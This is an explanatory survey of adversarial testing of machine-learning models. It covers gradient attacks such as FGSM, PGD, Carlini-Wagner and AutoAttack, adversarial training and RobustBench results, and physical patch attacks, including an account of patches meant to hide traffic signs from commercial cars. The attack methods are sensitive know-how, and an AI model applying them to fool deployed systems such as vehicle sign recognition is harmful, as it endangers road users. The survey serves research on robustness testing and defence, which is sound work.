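# Adversarial testing in computer vision, language, speech and reinforcement learning

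## What an adversarial test consists of

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs or conditions that an opponent could choose to make an AI system fail. It is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against those attacks. An ordinary test measures how often a system makes mistakes on typical inputs, while an adversarial tester looks for the worst input that an opponent with specified capabilities could supply. Researchers use adversarial testing on systems that recognise images, process text, transcribe speech or take actions over time.

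Adversarial testing began with spam filters. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied simple filters that gave each word a weight, added up the weights in a message and blocked the message if the total was too high. A spammer could get past the filter by misspelling the most incriminating words or adding words typical of honest mail, and people could still read the message.

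For some years researchers hoped that models more complicated than a weighted sum would resist such tricks. In 2013 two groups independently showed that neural networks did not. Biggio's group came from computer security and wanted to get past detectors of spam and malicious software. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group expected to see obvious changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Many later papers date the field from that discovery, but Biggio and Roli consider this a misconception.

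### Models, losses and gradients

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input x, performs a long chain of arithmetic on it and returns an output f(x). The arithmetic contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. Training requires examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and a loss L, which is a formula that turns the model's output and the correct answer into a single number, low when the two agree and high when they do not. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If an image classifier gives "pig" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a pig, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "pig" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

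The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each adjustable number, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Training computes the gradient for the parameters, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The gradient can also be computed for the input, with the parameters held fixed, and it then shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. In *Lecture 11*, notes for a course at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe an attack as a reversal of training in which the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss.

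Four kinds of system appear often in the literature. An image classifier receives a grid of pixels, each represented by a few numbers for brightness and colour, and returns a label. A text classifier receives a passage and returns a label such as "spam". A language model receives a passage and returns a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and it produces text by repeating that step. A speech recogniser receives a waveform, made up of thousands of air-pressure measurements per second, and returns a transcript.

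At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, takes an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from an observation. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode such as one game or one drive, often with later rewards discounted.

### The general form of the test

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model fails on it, although the correct answer has not changed. The alteration itself is the perturbation, written δ, so the altered input is x + δ. The tester decides on a set S of perturbations that the opponent may use, and then tries to solve this problem:

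maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in S.

The attacker searches all permitted changes to an input for the one that takes the model's output furthest from the correct answer, as measured by the loss. Attackers use the loss instead of the error itself because it changes gradually and has a gradient to follow, while an error is either present or absent and doesn't show which direction to search. A high loss doesn't guarantee a wrong output, so the tester still has to check the output.

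Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a neural network of realistic size. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) classes it as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Every practical attack is therefore an approximation, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one that exists.

Szegedy and colleagues started from the reverse problem of finding the smallest δ that produces a wrong output. This measures how sensitive a model is. For security, Biggio and Roli prefer to fix the amount of change and let the attacker do as much damage as possible within that limit, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

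Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the maximisation inside training. In this method, called adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters that make the average loss small even when the attacker chooses the worst δ for each example. In practice, the developer generates adversarial examples against the current model, trains on them with their correct answers, and generates new ones as the model changes.

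### What the tester must fix beforehand

The formula leaves most decisions open. For a result to mean anything, the tester must first specify the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge, the changes allowed, how to judge whether the correct answer has stayed the same, and how to score the test. The assumptions about the first three make up the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, claims about a defence are either impossible or trivial to refute.

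An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong output that the attacker chose in advance. The formula above is for untargeted attacks. In the targeted version given in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), the tester replaces y with the chosen wrong answer and minimises the loss. Sometimes only one kind of error matters. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and much less about the reverse. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks on particular users or samples, and call attacks that aim for a particular wrong output "error-specific".

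Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The number of queries may be limited, and the output may be only the final label. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the range in between "gray-box" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US standards institute NIST.

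An attacker with only black-box access can still train a surrogate model for the same task, attack it using its gradients, and try the results on the real target. This works to the extent that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also causes a failure in another. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume an attacker who knows everything about the defence except a small replaceable secret such as a key. This rule comes from cryptography, where it is called Kerckhoffs's principle. A model that truly resists a fully informed attacker also resists a less informed one, but the converse does not hold.

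The set S usually comes with a perturbation budget, a limit on how large or how frequent the alteration may be. For images a common budget is a number ε by which no pixel value may change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers seldom work under such a limit, and distinguish five degrees of freedom:

| What the attacker may submit | Condition |
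|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A person cannot tell the altered input from the given original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | The change may be obvious, but the original content must survive |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input at all, provided it looks genuine to a person |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a required content or function |
| Unconstrained input | Anything |

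One example of content preservation is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a thick border, so a test that allowed only invisible changes would miss the attacks that pirates actually use.

A universal perturbation is harder to find because one fixed δ has to cause failures on many different inputs. An attacker can find it in advance and then apply it to inputs that were not known at the time.

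The formula keeps the answer y fixed while the input x changes, so the tester must separately establish that y is still correct. Tests on images usually assume that a change that is small by some numerical measure does not alter what the picture shows. In tests with malicious software, the altered program must still do its harm. If y is no longer correct, the test result is worthless, because the model should change its answer.

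Testers score attacks in several ways. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that cause the defined failure, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still gets right under attack. If a classifier is right on 90 of 100 pictures and an attack turns 45 of those 90 into errors, robust accuracy is 45%. The attack success rate is 50% if the tester counts only pictures that the model first got right, as many papers do, though Carlini and colleagues note that the convention varies. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget. Testing at a single budget can mislead, since the model that is more accurate on clean inputs may lose its accuracy at a smaller budget. For a speech recogniser the score may be the number of wrong words in the transcript, and for an agent it may be the loss of return.

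### Random noise, hard inputs and poisoning

Testers also add random noise to inputs, but this measures average-case behaviour, whereas an adversarial test looks for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An opponent who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

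A deliberate change to a model's inputs can have a much larger effect than a random change of the same size. The reason is easiest to see in a model that only computes a weighted sum, as early spam filters did. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers such a model with n inputs and weights of average size m, where an attacker can change each input by up to ε. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n. Random changes mostly cancel, so their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of n. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, the deliberate change moves the total about a hundred times as far as a typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same effect to appear.

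Inputs can also be hard without anyone intending them to be, such as a photograph taken in fog, speech in an unfamiliar accent or an ambiguous sentence. Failures on these inputs matter in proportion to how often they occur. An adversarial input may practically never occur by chance, and its frequency depends on whether somebody has a motive to make it. The border between the two kinds is not sharp. Gilmer and colleagues call an input adversarial if an attacker designed it to cause a mistake, whether or not it started as an alteration of another input. On that view, the difference lies in who supplied the input, which need not be unusual in itself.

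The attacks described so far, which the security literature calls evasion, alter the inputs to a trained model. Poisoning attacks tamper with what the model learns from during training, for instance by adding mislabelled examples to the training data or falsifying an agent's rewards. Backdoor attacks combine the two, since the attacker plants a trigger during training and later presents an input that contains it.

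### Why the formula fits images best

Pixel values can change in tiny steps, so adding a perturbation δ to an image x produces another image, and the gradient gives a useful direction for changing each pixel. A small enough total change does not alter the image's content. Adding a perturbation to a sound waveform also produces another waveform, and the gradient is useful there too, but a numerically small change can still be easy to hear.

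In text, no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad", so x + δ has no literal meaning and S becomes a list of permitted swaps, insertions and deletions. The gradient can at most help choose which swap to try. Replacing just one word, such as "not" with "now", can reverse a sentence's meaning and therefore the correct answer. For general-purpose language models, y may not even exist, because many requests have no single correct reply. *Position* (2025), a paper on the state of the field, argues on these grounds that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

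The formula assumes that x is fixed before the attack starts, but an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions. One false observation may send a car down a different street, and from then on every camera image differs from those of the undisturbed drive, so there is no original to compare them with. The tester has to search over whole sequences of perturbations, because a change that does no visible harm at one step may ruin the return fifty steps later.

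## Small changes to pixels: measuring distance between images

For images, testers usually define the set S of permitted perturbations by a distance. They treat a picture as a list of numbers, subtract the original list from the altered one, and accept the perturbation if the size of the difference stays within a limit. Much of the research uses three collections of pictures. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, because every pixel has a number for each of red, green and blue. An image file stores each number as a brightness level from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these levels to between 0 and 1, so one level is 1/255.

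### Three norms

A norm is a formula that turns a perturbation δ into a single number for its size. For a picture with n numbers, the common ones are:

- L-infinity: the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|
- L2: √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)
- L1: |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|

The L-infinity norm limits the change to each number separately. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, an attacker may change every number in the picture by up to eight brightness levels. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. A budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single number by half the full range, or all 3,072 numbers by about 2.3 levels each. L1 limits the total change. A budget of 4 lets the attacker take four numbers from darkest to brightest, or change about 127 numbers by eight levels each. Some attacks use a fourth measure, L0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changed.

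Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. A perturbation that changes every channel value in a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

### How invisible changes add up

Small changes to many pixels add up in an image classifier, as they do in the weighted sum described earlier. If a classifier with weights w₁ to wₙ outputs "dog" when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero and "cat" when it is below, an attacker who may change each input by ε can lower the sum by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

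Suppose that a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog scores 1.5 and that the weights have an average absolute value of 0.02, so their absolute values add up to about 61.4. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower the score by 1.93 to −0.43, which changes the answer to "cat". Larger pictures make the attack easier. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, and with weights of the same size, changing each number by one brightness level could shift the score by 21.

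Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25, which is a quarter of the full pixel range. A change that large is easy to see, but MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, so people can still read the digits.

It is less certain that neural networks fail for the same reason. Many networks compute a function made of many flat pieces, and the network is exactly a weighted sum only within a single piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its adversarial version usually lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This rules out the linear explanation if it is taken literally. However, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed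 the straight line from ordinary pictures to their adversarial versions and found that the network's score for the wrong class changed almost in proportion to the distance, with a correlation above 0.9. The score can change almost linearly even along a path that crosses many pieces, so the weighted sum remains a useful approximation.

### Following the gradient

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the same reasoning to a neural network:

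x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The tester raises each pixel value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. The size of the gradient doesn't matter, because an L-infinity limit allows every pixel value to change by the full ε, even those with little effect. The method needs only one gradient computation. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, it caused a convolutional network to misclassify 87.15% of the images, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

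A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the model is linear. In a neural network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient and move every number by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
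3. Pull back any number that has moved too far. If a brightness level started at 100 and has reached 111, a budget of eight levels puts it back at 108.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

Mądry and colleagues compared the fast gradient sign method with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and to 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only the single-step attack would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

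Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a mediocre perturbation. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, so the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

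PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner returned to the original question of Szegedy's group, which was how small a perturbation can be and still produce a chosen wrong label t. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where ‖δ‖₂ is the L2 size of the perturbation and f measures how far the attack is from success. To compute f, the attacker takes the highest score among the other classes and subtracts the score of t. These scores, called logits, are the network's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. Once t has the highest score, f stops falling and the attacker gains only by making δ smaller. A setting called κ moves that stopping point, for attackers who want the network to be confident in its error.

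The constant c sets the balance between changing the label and keeping the perturbation small. If c is too small, the label never changes. If it is too large, the search moves quickly towards the wrong label but doesn't keep the perturbation small. To find the smallest value that works, the attacker tries 20 values of c, narrowing the range each time, and runs up to 10,000 gradient steps for each.

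Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so Carlini and Wagner write each altered value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in that range, and let the search adjust w freely. Image files also store brightness in whole levels, so the altered values must be rounded, which can undo a very small perturbation. If that happens, the attacker changes one value at a time by one level until the attack works again.

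Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f, and the best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of a probability), which most earlier attackers had used. Its gradient is tiny near the original picture, so the search needs a very large c to start changing the picture, and that c then outweighs the distance term once the picture has changed. With the better objective, they made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, give wrong labels by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value. They also reached a 100% success rate against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

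### AutoAttack

An attack with many settings is easy to set up badly, and a tester who does so will report a robust accuracy that is too high. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two such weaknesses in PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. If a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds the gradient of this loss to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction in which to change the image. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, even though the network's answers stay the same.

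Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with settings that the tester does not touch:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step is 2ε. At set checkpoints the program halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR is the same search with another loss. It takes the gap between the scores of the correct class and a target class and divides it by a gap among the highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The program tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores in turn.
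- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the picture across the boundary into each of nine target classes. The attack succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradient. It makes random changes, keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, and stops after 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Their results can differ widely. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 defence had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0% under APGD-DLR. Another stayed at 79.28% under FAB but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. A defence that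 passes it can still be vulnerable to an attack adapted to that defence.

On networks with ordinary adversarial training, AutoAttack's two gradient searches find nearly all the failures. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on small networks trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training, and FAB and Square Attack found no further failures. Its CIFAR-10 networks reached 50.45% robust accuracy.

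### Adversarial training and the RobustBench standings

With θ for the model's parameters, Mądry and colleagues write the aim of adversarial training as

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies computing the training gradient at the worst perturbation. Its conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, but the loss under attack still fell steadily in the experiments.

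Adversarial training requires a strong enough attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the fast gradient sign method at a large ε, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of examples it produces but remained defenceless against PGD. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label.

RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tracks the method's progress. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a normally trained network's accuracy falls from 94.78% on unaltered pictures to 0% under attack. The 2018 entry from Mądry's group keeps 44.04%. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 93.68% on unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. A variant of the same network scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but ranks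 second because a better-adapted attack lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

These standings have barely changed since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) notes that no model in the ranking is newer than 2024.

More computing power alone is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic images. They fitted formulas to the results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available then.

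### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report how accurate the same network would have been without adversarial training. Bunzel made that comparison for 186 models from four RobustBench rankings, subtracting the clean accuracy of an undefended reference model from that of each robust model. The references include the best published result on the same images, the median published result, and a network of the same architecture. CIFAR-100, in the third row below, resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

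| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to best undefended model | Mean gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 points | −7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 points | −4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 points | −13.96 points |
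| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 points | −8.52 points |

The last column is the fairer measure of how much accuracy is lost in making a model robust, since the best undefended models often have newer architectures or more training data. It covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for an undefended network with exactly the same architecture, including just nine in the L2 ranking and ten for CIFAR-100. Even for these models, the undefended network may have been trained differently.

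The loss of clean accuracy is also smaller for the strongest models. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models at 8/255 trail the best undefended model by 5.85 points on average, about half the average gap for the whole ranking. The top-ranked model is only about one point less accurate on clean images than the undefended network on RobustBench, although it is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. But on CIFAR-100, the ten most robust models trail the best undefended one by 21 points.

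### How the norm shapes the finding

Attacks under an L1 limit tend to make large changes to a few pixel values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether models are especially weak against such concentrated changes. They kept the L1 limit but also capped how far any single value could move, with caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. They ran three attacks on six combinations of images and normally trained models.

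In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate (median 97%) under a cap of 32/255 or tighter on the change to any single number. The largest change to any single number fell by about 80%, while the perturbation spread over nearly three times as many numbers. Against one ImageNet classifier, an attack that succeeded on 89.03% of pictures without a cap still succeeded on 84.99% when no number could change by more than four levels. The attacks had produced concentrated changes because the L1 norm permits them, but most could succeed without them.

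Results were less consistent for models with adversarial training. Against two models trained under an L-infinity limit, one attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, while another kept its success under caps of 64/255 and 4/255. A network that has learned to resist small changes everywhere may be more vulnerable to large changes in a few places, but the attacks' conflicting results leave this uncertain.

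How a tester enforces the limit also affects an attack's success rate. Shirian and colleagues found that one attack succeeded 3.83% of the time when it ran without a limit and they trimmed the large changes afterwards, compared with 91.94% when it stayed within the same limit throughout the search.

### Does a small norm mean an unchanged image?

All of these scores assume that a perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes within the budget that do alter the correct label, such as changing 20 pixels to turn a 3 into a 5. A model that still labels the image a 3 is then wrong, and more robust models are more likely to make this mistake.

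Tramèr and colleagues showed that a valid robustness certificate can cover pictures whose correct answer has changed. Their clearest case is an MNIST classifier with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test pictures, no L-infinity change of up to 0.4 can alter its answer. They altered digits within that limit, some by program and some by hand, and asked people to label them. People changed their label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The classifier agreed with them on only 12% of the handmade examples, about chance level for ten digits.

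A budget of 0.4 is far larger than those used for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the same conflict would appear in photographs once models became robust enough, and a human study by Bartoldson and colleagues partly supports this prediction. Three people and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures on which AutoAttack had succeeded against the leading model at 8/255. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class.

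If people correctly labeled every picture that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues note that this is close to the ceiling their formulas predict. The agreement is suggestive, but the study was small and all three participants belonged to the research team. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so tiny that people misread some of them without any attack. The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, which implies that they also got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. The invalid pictures make up about 7% of the whole test set, so they account for most, but not all, of the shortfall in human accuracy.

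Perturbations can affect what people see even when the picture seems unchanged, so "imperceptible" is too strong a word for some of them. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Elsayed's group in which pictures made to fool ordinary networks also misled people, though only when they had little time to look. In 2023 Gaziv's group used robust networks to make the perturbations. Small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs then misled people more easily, and extra time did not always help.

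The assumption also fails in the other direction, because a change with a large norm can leave the subject of a picture the same. Rotating a handwritten 7 by a few degrees leaves it a 7, but some pixels along the edges of the stroke go from ink to blank paper. The L-infinity distance is then close to 1, more than three times the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. L2 distance has the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph, which still showed a goldfinch.

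Researchers who use norms can reply that a norm sets a minimum requirement and does not have to model perception. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measures human perception perfectly, but anyone can quickly check whether a perturbation fits the budget, without asking people to label thousands of pictures. The requirement is hard to dispute for very small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an ordinary image file discards differences of less than one brightness level, so a classifier has no good reason to react to them. A model that fails within a small budget clearly does not see as people do, but meeting this minimum requirement is not enough to show that a model does.

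Tramèr and colleagues criticise the norms, but their proof supports this reply. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, one could label any picture correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Building a perfect distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier, and testers who waited for a perfect distance could not test anything.

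Requiring a model to resist every permitted change makes sense only while the budget is too small to change the correct answer. On MNIST, a budget of 0.4 is too large, and a model that meets the requirement is making mistakes. Mądry and colleagues note that above 0.5 an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the requirement is still sound for most pictures, and the test easily separates a model with 44% robust accuracy from one with 74%. It would be much less useful for ranking models near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the test, which would raise their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%.

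## Patches and printed objects: attacks that must work in front of a camera

To change single pixel values, an attacker needs access to the image file that the model receives. Someone without that access, such as a person at the roadside targeting a passing car, can only change what the camera sees. The distance, the light, the printer's inks and the camera's sensor then determine the pixel values, and a change of eight brightness levels would rarely survive. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Outline of Deception* that attacks on physical objects usually need much larger changes than attacks on image files.

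Many physical attackers therefore use a patch. In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixels in any way, but only inside a small region, and the change may be plainly visible. Let m be a mask that is 1 for every pixel inside the region and 0 for every pixel outside it, and let p be the contents of the patch. The altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p.

The perturbation budget is the size of the region the patch may cover. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 by 224 image and leaves the rest unchanged. The altered image's L-infinity distance from the original can be as high as 1, far above the usual budgets.

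The weighted sum from the previous section shows why such a small region can be enough. The dog picture scored 1.5, and its 3,072 numbers had weights of 0.02 on average. A patch covering 5% of the picture contains about 154 numbers. If the attacker moves each of them by half the full range in the harmful direction, the score falls by 1.54 and the answer changes to "cat".

Testers assume that the correct answer stays the same because most of the object remains in view, but this is false when the patch covers the part that identifies the object. Ji and colleagues observe that effective attacks on traffic signs typically cover the numbers, text or symbols. A speed-limit sign with no legible number has no correct reading. Their method instead puts the patch along the edge of the sign and matches it to the sign's colours and texture, with success rates of up to 90%. Other attackers leave the patch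 visible but make it look innocent, as in the imitation graffiti that Waseda University's *A paper got accepted!* announced in 2026.

### Expectation over transformation

A patch that works in one photograph may fail when the camera moves a metre closer. Expectation over transformation, the standard remedy, optimises the patch for many viewing conditions at once:

maximise over p: average over t in T of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y).

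Here t is one set of conditions, such as an angle, a distance, a brightness and a printing error, and T is the range of conditions the attacker expects. A(x, p, t) is the picture a camera would take of scene x containing patch p under conditions t.

Nobody can compute the average over all possible conditions, so the attacker samples:

1. Draw a few dozen random sets of conditions.
2. Simulate the picture for each one and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch.
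3. Average these gradients and move the patch a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Draw new conditions and repeat.

If darkening one spot on the patch helps the attack at ten metres and harms it at twenty, the gradients for the two distances largely cancel when averaged, and the spot barely changes. The resulting pattern works under most of the sampled conditions. Attackers who play sound through a loudspeaker into a room use the same averaging.

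Printing causes further errors, so attackers add terms to the loss to allow for them. Sharif and colleagues introduced a "non-printability score", which penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Another common term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low produces smooth areas of colour, which remain visible in a blurred photograph better than fine detail does.

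Three demonstrations made physical attacks widely known. In 2017 Brown and colleagues at Google printed a colourful sticker that made an image classifier output "toaster" when the sticker was placed beside other objects. The same sticker worked in many scenes, which made it a universal perturbation. Athalye and colleagues, who introduced expectation over transformation, used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on real stop signs and made a classifier mislabel the signs. They called their method robust physical perturbations, or RP2, and also adapted it to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it.

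### Traffic signs in front of commercial cars

All three demonstrations used models that the researchers could inspect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether such patches also work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from one of the fifteen best-selling brands in the United States. They did not disclose which result belonged to which car.

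The team tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop the car from detecting a sign. They chose the three published methods that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from their inventors. On the original models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the later results.

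The cars' software was a black box, so the team made each patch on a surrogate model. The surrogates were two public detectors, YOLOv5, which processes a picture in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, giving five pairings of car and sign. Three methods and two surrogates brought the total to 30 combinations. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in afternoon sun.

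A run counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. Both successful combinations targeted the stop-sign function of the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. The method by Jia and colleagues, which had fooled an unnamed commercial vehicle in their own paper, failed on all four cars.

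With only three runs per row, a single row of failures proves little, because an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. However, 28 such rows make a high general success rate very unlikely. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the team had tested one model from each of four brands.

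### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues then investigated why the attacks did so poorly. They parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present, even after a minute. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, whereas these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position. The design makes sense for speed limits, since a new limit applies only from the sign onwards, and the cars displayed it only as they passed.

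Such a memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. To hide a sign, the attacker must succeed at every moment when the car could detect and store it. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once. Suppose that the approach contains k such moments, and that the attack succeeds with probability q at each, independently of the others. Then

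- hiding succeeds with probability qᵏ
- a false sign appears with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

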